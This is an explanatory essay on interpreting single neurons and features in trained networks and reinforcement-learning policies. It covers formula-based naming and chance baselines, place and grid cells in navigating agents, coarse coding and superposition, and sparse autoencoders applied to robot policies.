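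A claim that a region is nameable therefore needs a limit on the length of the name. The best formula of up to five terms always scores at least as high as the best of up to four on the same states, so a higher score doesn't show that the longer name is more accurate. Mu and Andreas found that the gains became small after ten terms in their image classifier. The number of possible formulas roughly measures the freedom that each extra term adds. Specifying one of the lander's three-term formulas takes about 16 yes-or-no choices, and specifying one with five terms takes about 28.

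The choice of vocabulary can matter just as much. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares different sources of labels for the same range of activations in an image classifier. The average score was 0.077 with labels from human annotators and between 0.189 and 0.269 with labels from computer models. With every source, the neurons were active in 36% to 39% of the labelled area, but the human labels covered only 9% of the neurons' activity, while the computer models' labels covered up to 50%. Much of the improvement seems to come from labelling more of the image.

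The name should also compete with a different kind of description. A good rival for the lander is a single threshold on a weighted sum of the state variables:

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈ + b > 0

Logistic regression, a statistical method, can estimate the eight weights and the constant from the neuron's on-off record. The resulting weighted sum can express slanted boundaries, which a formula with separate thresholds cannot. It also has more adjustable numbers than a short formula, so the comparison must use held-out episodes. A perfect match is always possible for a first-layer neuron, because the neuron itself computes a weighted sum of this kind, but the result is uncertain for neurons in later layers.

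To test whether a region is spatial, the researcher can fit the rival weighted sum twice, once with all eight variables and once with only x and y. If the full version scores 0.95 and the positional version 0.94, the other six variables, such as speed and angle, add very little. If the positional version scores only 0.80, the neuron depends on more than position, at least in the states that this agent visits. A weighted sum can miss a curved or enclosed region, so the comparison is worth repeating with a more flexible model.

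### How many of the discoveries are false?

If a researcher tests 64 neurons and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, about three will pass even if none of the matches is real. Showing only the best examples makes the layer look more orderly than it is. Statisticians limit chance matches by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this approach to a small language model, Pythia-70M. The study examined features rather than neurons. They came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The question was which features help to tell positive from negative film reviews. The procedure was as follows:

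1. Select the 512 most active of 32,768 features and record them on 4,096 sentences.
2. Create an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff. Knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but they contain no additional information about whether a review is positive.
3. Train a classifier on the originals and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero.
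4. For each feature, subtract the size of the knockoff's weight from the size of the original's weight to get a difference W.
5. Choose the lowest threshold t at which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1.

If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is as likely to win as the original, so the number of clear wins for knockoffs is an estimate of how many originals won by luck. In this experiment, 129 features passed, which means knockoffs won by the same margin at most 11 times, since (1 + 11)/129 is just under 0.1.

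Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the features carry information about the task and the rest are noise or spurious. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a relevant feature can fail if the test is too weak or if a similar feature already gives the classifier the same information. The 10% limit is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of these 129 features are false positives. The theory also assumes that the distribution of the features is known, and the study approximates it with a bell-shaped one, which is a poor fit for features that are often exactly zero. The study covers only one layer and one random seed. A feature that passes the test may still have no influence on the model's output.

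The same idea suits the lander, with untrained neurons in place of the knockoffs. The researcher would pair each trained neuron with an untrained one of similar firing rate and subtract the untrained neuron's held-out score from the trained neuron's. If 30 trained neurons scored at least 0.1 higher than their partners and 2 scored at least 0.1 lower, the estimated share of false discoveries among the 30 would be (1 + 2)/30, or 10%. This estimate is rough because neurons in the same network are not independent, but it is more informative than the three best examples.

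### What to report for each neuron

A researcher who wants to name a neuron can fix the vocabulary and the maximum length before the search, and then report five things next to the formula:

1. The neuron's firing rate, with the score of an always-true description.
2. The chance score, from running the same search on activations and states from mismatched episodes.
3. The scores of neurons with similar firing rates in several untrained networks.
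4. The formula's score on held-out episodes.
5. The held-out score of the best rival, such as a threshold on a weighted sum.

The table below does this for two invented neurons with the same published score:

| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the states used in the search | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Firing rate, and score of an always-true description | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Search on mismatched episodes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
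| Typical untrained neuron | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Score on held-out episodes | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Best weighted sum on held-out episodes | 0.97 | 0.84 |

The formula for neuron P describes it barely better than "always on" does, and a weighted sum describes it much better. Neuron Q has a real match that holds up in new episodes and that untrained networks don't usually produce. A weighted sum scores only 0.01 higher than Q's formula, so there is little reason to give up the shorter name. If that name is "low and to the left", there would be good evidence that Q responds to a spatial region people can name, although Q might still not affect which action the policy chooses.

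## Neurons tuned to places in navigating agents

Neuroscientists were naming single cells after places decades before anyone tried it with artificial networks. In 1971, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that respond to where the rat is. Researchers have since described other types, and they now look for the same types in trained agents:

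- A place cell fires much more strongly in one patch of the environment, its place field, than elsewhere.
- A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular way, wherever it is.
- A border cell fires along a wall or another edge.
- A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor.

Place cells and border cells respond to spatial regions that people can name. A head-direction cell's region is just as easy to name, but it is a range of directions rather than a location. If reinforcement learning produces neurons that represent places, agents that navigate rooms and mazes are good candidates to have them.

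### Rate maps and spatial information

A rate map shows how a neuron's average activity varies across the floor. To make one, a researcher divides the floor into small squares, or bins, records the agent's position and the neuron's activation at every step, and averages the activations in each bin. If the researcher summed the activations instead, the spots the agent visits most would look like place fields.

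A neuron's rate map averages over every variable except position, which can be misleading. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the agent faces south, and the agent always walks down the east side of a room to reach a goal in the south-east corner. If the agent rarely faces south anywhere else, the rate map will show a clear patch on the east side. Trained agents often follow such habitual routes. To separate place from heading, the researcher has to put the agent at each spot facing many directions.

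The standard summary of a rate map is a formula that Skaggs, McNaughton and Gothard published in 1992. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025), in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, use a version that gives the information about position in bits per time step:

I = p₁r₁ log₂(r₁/r) + p₂r₂ log₂(r₂/r) + …

Here pᵢ is the share of time the agent spends in bin i, rᵢ is the neuron's average activation there, and r is its average activation over the whole recording. A bin where the neuron is inactive adds nothing to the total, and the total is zero if the neuron is equally active everywhere. Dividing by r gives the information per unit of activity, or per spike in an animal.

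Suppose an agent spends equal time in the four quarters of a square room:

| Neuron | North-west | North-east | South-west | South-east | Bits per step | Bits per unit of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Only the south-west contributes for neuron A. Its overall average is 0.25, so the sum is 0.25 × 1 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.5.

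Neuron B has the same field as A but ten times the activation, so it scores ten times as many bits per step. The difference in activation means little in an artificial network, because the next layer can compensate with weights a tenth as large. Neuron C carries almost no information about position, but it would still show a bright patch in the south-west on a map whose colours run from the neuron's lowest value to its highest, which is a common way to draw such maps.

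Spatial information measures how much a neuron's activity depends on position, and a neuron can score well without having a single region to name. Neuron D scores as many bits per step as A, but the two quarters of the room where it is active are at opposite corners. In a finite recording, even a neuron whose activity doesn't depend on position will usually score slightly above zero, so this measure needs a chance baseline, as logical formulas do.

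### Grid cells have no single place

Grid cells are an extreme case of the problem with neuron D. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a recurrent network of 2,048 neurons to predict a simulated animal's next sensory input in an arena 220 cm wide. Some of the neurons developed grid-like maps with an average spacing of 25.6 cm. A neuron with that spacing has about 85 fields in the arena, so an observer who knows only that it is at its peak can narrow the animal's position to about 85 places.

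Four numbers describe the ideal pattern: its spacing, its angle and its shift in two directions. A person can therefore name the pattern, but the name doesn't refer to a place. A vocabulary of thresholds on x and y, like the one for the lander, would need a separate term for nearly every field. A search limited to five terms would therefore give the neuron a low score, even though its activity depends almost entirely on position.

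Grid cells are also hard to count because the number depends on the scoring threshold and the random seed. Researchers use a grid score, which is high when the pattern in a neuron's activity map matches itself after a turn of 60 degrees but not after one of 30. Wang and colleagues counted 58 grid-like neurons in their main network with a threshold of 0.3 and 542 with a threshold of 0.1. Across ten random seeds, the count at the stricter threshold averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19, while the number of place-like neurons stayed close to 299.

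That network learned to predict without any reward, and so did the one that produced the best-known grid-like units in an artificial agent, described in Banino and colleagues' *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018). As Jude and Hennig point out in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks* (2020), those units appeared in a network that learned to predict its position from its velocity. Banino and colleagues then used the grid-like code in an agent that learned to reach goals by reinforcement learning. Their work is evidence that such a code can help a policy, but not that learning a policy creates it.

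*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) argues that grid-like units in models trained to track position owe more to particular design choices than to the task itself. Wang and colleagues note that earlier networks of this type were trained to predict either coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, so the training target already contained a spatial code.

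The newer network avoids such targets, but its results also depend on design. In the main version, each neuron can only excite or only inhibit the others, as in the brain. Removing this constraint reduced the number of grid-like neurons among those without direct input from 58 to 3. The rest had irregular stripes or several scattered patches. A weaker finding does hold across random seeds, as every network developed some neurons with roughly periodic fields.

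Grid-like activity isn't specific to spatial tasks either. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reported it in feedforward networks trained on non-spatial tasks, so a lattice in a rate map doesn't show what a network learned to do.

### What agents trained by reward develop

*Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2023) adapts a classic experiment in which a mouse swims through cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. The simulated pool is a square, 300 units on each side, and the platform is always in the south-east. The agent has 12 lines of sight, each returning the colour and distance of the wall it meets. In the main version, the only landmark is a small poster on the north wall. The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or do nothing, and earns a reward of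 1 for reaching the platform.

The policy was a recurrent network with 16 neurons per layer, trained with PPO. Liu and Borisyuk used episodes from 216 starting positions to make rate maps for neurons in the policy branch's first layer after the recurrent layer. They gave each map a spatial score, which is high when strong activity of the same sign is clustered together. They also computed a similar score for heading.

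Some neurons responded in one patch of the pool, and others in several. But agents trained on the reward alone had some of the least coherent maps. Spatial scores were higher when agents also had to answer a multiple-choice question about their situation at each step, and highest when they had to identify which quadrant of the pool they were in. So the clearest place-like tuning developed in agents whose training had already divided the pool into named regions.

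Agents with higher direction scores, which measure tuning to heading, swam straight to the platform more often. Spatial scores, which measure tuning to position, were less closely related to good navigation. Liu and Borisyuk suggest this is because the platform never moves, so it helps the agent to be able to head south-east consistently. The states in which a "facing south-east" neuron is active are easy to name, but they share a heading rather than a place. These results are correlations between agents, and the extra questions could have improved tuning and navigation separately.

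The maps may partly reflect where the agents spent their time. The formula in the paper divides the activity near each point by the total number of steps in all episodes, not by the time spent near that point. If the researchers' program did the same, a neuron with constant positive activation would look most active wherever the agent spent the most time. The researchers do observe that the maps follow the agents' routes, with rings for some agents that swim in circles.

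#### Place fields from a built-in sequence

Lin and colleagues modelled their agent's memory on the hippocampus. The agent sees a maze of 19 by 19 tiles from a first-person view and has to reach an invisible reward. One trained layer reduces each image to 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time. Each feature feeds its own chain of 71 units with fixed connections. An active feature switches on the first eight units of its chain, and the activity then moves along by one unit at each step, so twenty steps later units 21 to 28 are on.

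Each unit in a chain therefore records how long ago its feature was active. Suppose a feature responds to one corner of the maze. If the agent always takes the same route from there, unit 25 always comes on in the same stretch of corridor, and its rate map has a place field. If the agent takes a different route each time, the same unit comes on in many places. Lin and colleagues note that activity late in a chain stays informative only if the policy settles on consistent paths. Naming the unit after that stretch of corridor would describe the agent's habits as well as the unit, and the name could become inaccurate if the agent took a detour.

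Training made the 16 features more distinct from each other and increased the units' spatial information. When the researchers moved the reward from the lower right of the maze to the lower left corner and continued training, place fields shifted. Even an accurate name for a place field may therefore apply to only one version of the task.

The researchers also replaced the chains with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common recurrent network whose connections are all trainable. The LSTM agent, given features that were active most of the time, reached the goal in 93% of episodes, compared with 86% for the agent with chains and sparse features. Individual LSTM units were not tuned to particular places, but the combined activity of the output units came to depend on the distance between two locations, though unevenly across directions.

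An agent trained by reward can therefore navigate well without units that resemble place cells. We can't tell from this comparison which difference between the two agents matters most, because their inputs, memories and routes all differ. With sparse features, the LSTM agent succeeded in only 56% of episodes. Lin and colleagues suggest that the LSTM agent relies more on what it currently sees, while the other agent relies more on remembered landmarks.

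### Place fields from prediction

More typical place fields appear in networks that learn to predict what comes next. Jude and Hennig trained a network with 380 LSTM units that received the wall colours in a T-shaped maze, but not its position. It first learned to predict the next colours, then learned by Q-learning to turn left or right according to an earlier tone, while still predicting colours. They defined a place field as a connected area where a unit's activity exceeds 30% of its peak. After the first stage, most units had well-separated fields, which together covered the whole maze.

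During reward training, the fields of 50 of the 380 units drifted towards the reward locations, and by the end, 163 units had a field at the start of the maze. More units distinguished strongly between the point where the tone sounds and the point where the agent turns than between left and right turns.

Many units were also active outside their fields. When the researchers stopped the agent at the junction, units with fields in the left or right arm became active, though the agent was in neither. A readout trained to infer the agent's location from the network first followed the path to the reward, then jumped to the other arm. This sweep between the arms didn't appear in networks trained by Q-learning alone, although they also solved the task. So even when "the left arm" is the correct name for a unit's field, the agent isn't necessarily there whenever the unit is active. The unit may be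 related to a place the agent could go next.

Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, trained a network in a tree-shaped maze with 127 locations and found units that respond to regions of several sizes. The network learned only to predict the next location and whether it held a reward. A separate rule chose each action, either to gain information or to follow a map of values computed from the predicted rewards. Some of the units shown in the paper respond to a whole branch of the maze, others to a small area, a dead end or a particular path.

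A branch of the tree-shaped maze is a clearly defined region, but these units don't partition the maze, because the region for a branch overlaps with the region for a dead end within it. Shilova and colleagues selected the examples and don't report how many units of each type there are. Their network also receives the current location as an input, so it only has to group places, not discover them.

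### Place-like units in networks that never navigate

The place-like units in all these findings might have appeared even without training to navigate. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, tested this with networks built to recognize objects in photographs. They used two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, which relies less on the layout of the image. They tested a trained version of each network and an untrained version with random weights.

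The researchers placed a camera in a virtual laboratory and moved it over a square area with 17 by 17 locations. At each of the 289 locations, it took 24 pictures, one for every 15 degrees of heading. This gave 6,936 images, in which heading and location were unrelated. They then applied criteria from neuroscience to every unit:

- A place-like unit has a field that covers at least 10 pixels of its map and at most half the area.
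- A direction-like unit has an activity map that points clearly to one heading.
- A border-like unit is sufficiently more active near one wall than in the middle.

Many units in the trained networks met these criteria, and most of the active ones met more than one, often those for both place and direction. Untrained networks contained such units too, so meeting the criteria doesn't require a spatial task or any learning. Moving the camera slightly usually changes the image only slightly, so any smooth function of the image also varies smoothly over the floor, and some of these functions will have a single peak.

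Luo and colleagues also used a decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activations, to predict location, heading and distance to the nearest wall. They fitted it on as few as 30% of the locations and tested it on the others. Its predictions were far better than guessing at random or always choosing the centre. This held for every network they tested, including the untrained ones, although the untrained VGG-16 did somewhat worse than the trained version.

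Luo and colleagues then removed the units with the strongest spatial tuning and fitted a new decoder to the rest. The error hardly rose, even when they removed a large share of the units, and removing the same number at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights raised the error more, but decoding still worked after many of them were removed. They conclude that "spatial" cells arise inevitably in complex networks and have no special role in representing space.

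#### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the study with three reviews and a provisional response. One reviewer suspected that the virtual room made locations unusually easy to identify, because its walls have distinctive features that simple visual filters could detect. The reviewer also pointed out that several of these cell types keep working in the dark, when a network that depends on images would have no information. Another reviewer asked about grid cells, which the study leaves out.

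The quality of the tuning drew more damaging criticism. Most of the tuned units also depended on heading, and only a small minority were place-like and independent of it. The third reviewer thought some of the border-like units looked like detectors for a wall seen from a certain angle. The reviewer also considered the place-like examples weaker than those in the brain, and the criteria looser than the usual ones, such as spatial information. To support a claim about the brain, the researchers would have to show that real cells are no better tuned than the units in the control networks.

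The reviewers also questioned the decoding. One argued that fitting a decoder to spatial errors effectively turned an object-recognition network into a navigation network. This objection is weak because the researchers fitted only the decoder, not the networks' weights, so the fitting can't have created the units' tuning. A better objection was that decoding position from many weakly tuned units is unsurprising and doesn't measure spatial cognition. The third reviewer wanted a network that navigates, so that researchers could disable its tuned units and see whether it gets lost.

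Luo and colleagues replied that their networks are a null hypothesis for researchers to rule out, not a model of the brain. They noted that linear decoders are standard in neuroscience and that untrained networks gave similar results. They planned to blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight, and to vary the room to test whether the fields change with it.

The study's warning about baselines holds despite these objections, because even a loosely tuned unit in an untrained network can meet published criteria. Its claim that spatial cells are superfluous doesn't follow from the experiments. Position can still be decoded without these cells, so other units must carry the same information, but this doesn't show which units a brain or an agent relies on.

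#### What carries over to policies

The warning applies most directly to agents that take images as input, such as the one that Lin and colleagues built. Like the lander's neurons, these agents' units need to be compared with those of untrained networks, which in this case should receive the same images.

The removal experiment doesn't apply in the same way to a trained policy, because the object-recognition networks don't output actions. Luo and colleagues fitted a new decoder after each removal, so it could rely more on the remaining units. But a trained policy's later layers have fixed weights. If they depend on a place-like unit, removing that unit can change the agent's actions even though the rest of the layer contains the same information.

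### Decoding a position and using a neuron

"The network knows where it is" can mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Position can be decoded from the layer | A decoder predicts position in episodes on which it was not fitted |
| A neuron stands for a place | Its activity depends on position and little else, more clearly than in untrained networks |
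| The agent uses the neuron | Changing its activity, with the input unchanged, changes what the agent does |

Position can be decoded from a network's activity even when no single neuron represents a place. If one neuron computes x + vx and another computes x − vx, where x is position and vx is velocity, half their sum is exactly x, but each neuron's activity depends equally on both. We learn very little from decoding a lander's position, since the network receives it at every step.

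Decoding is more informative when the current input doesn't contain the answer. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train agents that sensed only their own movement to reach a point at a given distance and direction. The agents succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments, and their memory reached back about 1,000 steps. Maps of the surroundings emerged in this memory. A blind agent can't infer a building's layout from one moment's movement, so the network must have built up this information over time.

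The agents' maps were selective and depended on the task. Although the layer as a whole contained a map, the single neurons that Wijmans and colleagues highlight detect collisions, which can happen at any wall. People can name what these neurons detect, but the neurons don't correspond to particular places.

There is less evidence about whether agents use these neurons to navigate. Lin and colleagues tested this by shuffling the outgoing weights of selected units in the 128-unit layer that follows their chains. When they shuffled the weights of the 32 units with the least spatial information, the agent still reached the goal every time, in 1,065 frames on average. When they shuffled the weights of the 32 units with the most, the success rate fell by 4.9% and the average journey lengthened to 2,794 frames.

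The agent clearly relies on the second group. But the researchers ranked units by bits per step, a measure that rises with a unit's overall activity, as neurons A and B showed. The bottom 32 may include units that are rarely active, and shuffling their weights would make little difference regardless of what they responded to. To show that spatial tuning matters, rather than overall activity, the researchers would have to compare the top 32 with units that are just as active but less dependent on position. Even then, the result would describe the combined role of a quarter of the layer, not the role of any single neuron.

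## Position spread over many neurons

A group of neurons can determine an agent's position much more precisely than any one of them can. Suppose the position x runs from 0 to 10 and nine neurons have different thresholds: neuron 1 is on when x is above 1, neuron 2 when x is above 2, and so on. Each neuron alone indicates only whether x is above its threshold. At x = 6.4, neurons 1 to 6 are on and the other three are off, a pattern that occurs only between 6 and 7. Together, the nine neurons distinguish ten such intervals.

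Ten neurons that each responded to one cell would divide the line in the same way. The next layer could convert one code into the other, because subtracting neuron 7's output from neuron 6's gives 1 between 6 and 7 and 0 everywhere else. A linear decoder would therefore work equally well with either code.

Graded activations further widen the gap between names and information. A single neuron that computes ReLU(x) outputs the exact position, such as 6.4 at x = 6.4. But it is on at every position along the line, so a search based on "on" and "off" would return a description that is always true.

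### Coarse coding

Neurons with wide fields can locate an agent more precisely than the same number of neurons with narrow fields. Geoffrey Hinton made this argument in the 1980s and called the method coarse coding.

Scatter n neurons over a square floor with sides of length 1, and let each be on inside a circle of radius r. The pattern of active neurons changes whenever the agent crosses the edge of a circle. On a straight walk of length 1, the agent crosses every circle whose centre is within r of its path. That strip has an area of 2r and contains about 2rn centres. Each circle has an edge on the way in and another on the way out, so the pattern changes about 4nr times, ignoring what happens at the walls. With 100 neurons:

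| Radius of each field | Fields covering each point | Changes along the walk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 12.6 | 80 |

A hundred square fields that don't overlap would give only about ten changes. In k dimensions, the number of changes is proportional to n · rᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of fields and r is their radius. On a line, width makes no difference because every field has two ends. In the lander's six continuous dimensions, doubling the radius would multiply the changes by 32, as long as the fields stay small compared with the space.

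Wide fields make it hard for the next layer to respond very differently to two neighbouring spots, because the spots share most of their active neurons. Wide fields could also cause two objects on the same floor to produce patterns that the next layer can't separate.

In this example, a person could still name each neuron's place field, but the names would be broad and would overlap. Only the neurons together would divide the floor finely.

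### Mixed selectivity, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron can also fail to match a place because its activity depends on other variables as well as position, which neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The earlier example, z = −x − 0.5·vx, has mixed selectivity but still has a coherent meaning, namely that the craft is about to be left of the pad.

A polysemantic neuron responds in several situations that a person would consider unrelated. If a neuron were active both when the craft is far to the left and when its right leg touches down, no single idea would cover both cases. This judgement depends on the observer, since someone who knows more about the task may see a connection.

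Superposition is a property of a layer rather than of a neuron. It means that the layer represents more quantities than it has neurons, by giving them directions that are not at right angles. For example, two activations can carry three quantities if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only A is present, measuring the activations along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Applying a ReLU to each measurement sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the 1 for A. If A and B are both present, their measurements are each 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only when few quantities are present at once.

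A lander's position is always present, and the layer that Jiang and colleagues analysed has 64 neurons for a state of eight numbers, so it doesn't need superposition to represent position. It may still spread position over many neurons, because nothing in training requires one neuron per variable.

### Rotating a layer

Suppose two numbers in a layer are x and y. Turning the axes by 45 degrees replaces them with

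u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

The rotation loses no information, because (u + v)/√2 gives back x and (u − v)/√2 gives back y. A linear decoder therefore does equally well before and after it. But what each unit represents changes. The first number used to be positive in states "right of the pad", and it is now positive when x + y is positive. A rotation can thus turn a layer whose units are easy to name into one where no unit has a good name, or the reverse.

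This basis dependence would make single neurons arbitrary if the ReLU did not act on each neuron separately. For example, the ReLU turns pre-activations of 1 and −1 into 1 and 0. If we first rotate them to 0 and 1.41, the ReLU leaves both unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. Rotating a layer before its ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, even if the rotation is undone afterwards, and each neuron's boundary marks an actual bend in the network's response.

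The next layer can undo any rotation applied after the ReLU by adjusting its weights. So although the ReLU gives us a reason to examine individual neurons, it doesn't guarantee that they line up with anything a person would name. That reason is weaker in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result, because no ReLU acts on that total directly.

Researchers can test whether neurons are better units to name than random directions. Bau and colleagues ran this kind of test on an image network, and most of the concept detectors disappeared when they mixed the channels at random. For the lander, the researcher would rotate the 64 activations at random, set a threshold for each new unit so that it is on as often as an original neuron, and rerun the formula search. If the rotated units scored as well on held-out episodes, the success of the naming would not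 depend on using neurons as the units. If they scored worse, neurons would be better units than random directions, though some other set of directions might be better still.

### A decision tree for every neuron

Before looking for other directions, a researcher can measure how far single neurons already keep different situations apart. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fitted a decision tree to each neuron that predicts its activation from the state. Every path through the tree describes a region. They then scored how exclusively each region belongs to one neuron:

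(I₁ − I₂) / H

Here I₁ is the information that the best-matching neuron carries about whether the state is in the region. I₂ is the information from the next-best neuron, corrected for overlap between regions, and H is the total uncertainty about the region. A score of 1 would mean that one neuron identifies the region perfectly and no other neuron helps.

Ordinary fully connected networks averaged 0.30 on balancing a pendulum and 0.18 on running in HalfCheetah, both learned with PPO. They scored 0.14 on a driving task learned by copying recorded controls. Neural circuit policies, which are designed with few connections, reached 0.22 on HalfCheetah and 0.39 on driving. All of these scores are far from 1. A score can be low either because several neurons share the information about a region or because even the best neuron has little of it.

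The results look much better on another of their measures, modularity, which measures how much each neuron concentrates on one region. It was above 0.9 for every type of network. But modularity squares the ratio between a neuron's information about other regions and its information about the region it encodes best. A neuron with a fifth as much information about every other region still scores 0.96, so neurons can mix regions a good deal and still have high modularity.

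In the pendulum task, Wang, Xiao and colleagues found that neurons "roughly subdivide the state space into quadrants", which is the closest result to the claim about the lander. But the quadrants combine the pendulum's angle with its angular velocity, and trees that test one variable at a time tend to produce such shapes. One neuron they describe in detail covers both swinging clockwise on either side near the bottom and slowing a clockwise turn near the top.

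The researchers also tried to infer the region from the activation alone. On the pendulum, the state met only 24% to 47% of the inferred conditions on average, depending on the network type. A region may therefore predict a neuron's activation much better than the activation identifies the region.

On HalfCheetah, one neuron followed the phases of the gait, and another peaked when a foot touched down too early. Both neurons responded to events in the movement, which can happen anywhere along the track. The driving network had a neuron with finer responses when the car was right of the lane's centre. This is closer to encoding a place, but that network didn't learn from reward.

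### Searching for better directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions that have clearer meanings than neurons. It approximates a layer's activations h as a sum

h ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₘuₘ

where b is a constant, each u is a direction that the autoencoder learns, and each α is the strength of that feature, which can't be negative. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation and, in the common version, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the α's. Most of them are then zero for any given state. In the example with three quantities in two activations, a good autoencoder would find A, B and C, because each of them needs only one feature to describe it.

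The same pressure can cut a continuous quantity into pieces. Suppose a layer represents an agent's heading θ by the two numbers cos θ and sin θ, which trace a circle as the agent turns. An autoencoder that may use only one feature at a time could place eight directions 45 degrees apart. Its error would not exceed 0.38, and its features would look like detectors for north, north-east and so on. With sixteen directions, the error would stay below 0.20 and the zones would be half as wide. The researcher's settings determine the number of zones, and the layer itself has no border between north and north-east. Real autoencoders usually combine dozens of features, which makes the division less coarse but doesn't remove it.

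*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to an agent that first copied moves from a scripted program and then learned from reward. The agent sorts coloured shapes into four buckets. One of two hidden rules decides which shape belongs in which bucket, and the agent is told only whether each move was accepted. It tends to try one rule and switch to the other after a rejection.

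For each shape and bucket, the researchers collected the features that correctly indicated it at least 80% of the time they were on. Together, these features covered every decision for the buckets and 78.5% of decisions for the shapes. But when any feature in a bucket's group was on, the agent chose that bucket only 51% of the time on average, because the features' errors add up. One feature was on at the start of episodes when the agent sent a circle to bucket 1, a probing move that is right under only one of the rules.

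None of these features represents a place. The agent must output the coordinates of the object it picks, so its network must handle position somewhere. But Tan and colleagues tested only shapes and buckets. They also trained the autoencoder partly to predict the agent's choices, which favours features that track its actions.

### Robot policies trained on demonstrations

Most recent work with sparse autoencoders is on vision-language-action policies, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Most of these studies use OpenVLA or π0.5, which learned by copying demonstrations, so the findings are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

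Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, inspected 120 randomly chosen features and judged 95 of them interpretable. Interpretable did not mean general. A classifier, which they had trained on 30 hand-labelled features per data set, sorted all features into general ones and memorized ones, which respond to a particular episode or scene:

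| Policy and training data | General features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, DROID (1,545 tasks) | 719 of 6,649 | 10.8% |
| π0.5, LIBERO (130 tasks) | 188 of 7,175 | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA, part of LIBERO | 42 of 9,389 | 0.4% |

The reported general features correspond to steps of a task, such as lining up the gripper, grasping and carrying. The carrying feature grows stronger as the arm nears the spot where the object belongs. It therefore depends on the arm's position, but relative to a goal that changes from task to task.

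Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorized features comes from the method Swann and colleagues used, which averaged the activations for all parts of an image and instruction into one vector and had a person name the features. Ahmed and colleagues kept the parts separate and chose names from a fixed list. They accepted a name only if it was right at least 90% of the time in episodes not used to choose it.

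On OpenVLA, some names remained valid at new starting positions and on a new task. Single neurons, raw coordinates of the residual stream, random directions and an autoencoder for an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because in a set of thousands of features, most can be memorized and many can still be general.

Ahmed and colleagues state that no single coordinate has a meaning people can name, and they attribute this to superposition. But in π0.5 and another policy, LingBot-VLA, they found that raw coordinates in the part that produces the action matched some motions. On a physical robot, a linear decoder found every concept on the list in new attempts, while no coordinate or random direction matched any of them in the part of π0.5 that handles images and language. This is how a code spread over many units behaves. Either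 superposition or a rotation could produce such a code, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

The concepts on the list were states, such as "object grasped", and decisions, such as the direction of the next movement. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which doesn't use a sparse autoencoder, also reports directions for the speed and heading of motion.

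Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that places may be poor units for such tasks, because a robot may grasp and release an object at nearly the same spot or pass through one region in opposite directions. They therefore grouped key moments by camera image, gripper status and progress through the task as well as position, and looked for features that match these events.

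They also show that an autoencoder's list of features can look almost complete and still lack something the policy needs. At one layer of OpenVLA, the autoencoder reproduced 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but replacing the activations with this reproduction cut the robot's success rate from 68% to zero. The same replacement hardly affected π0.5.

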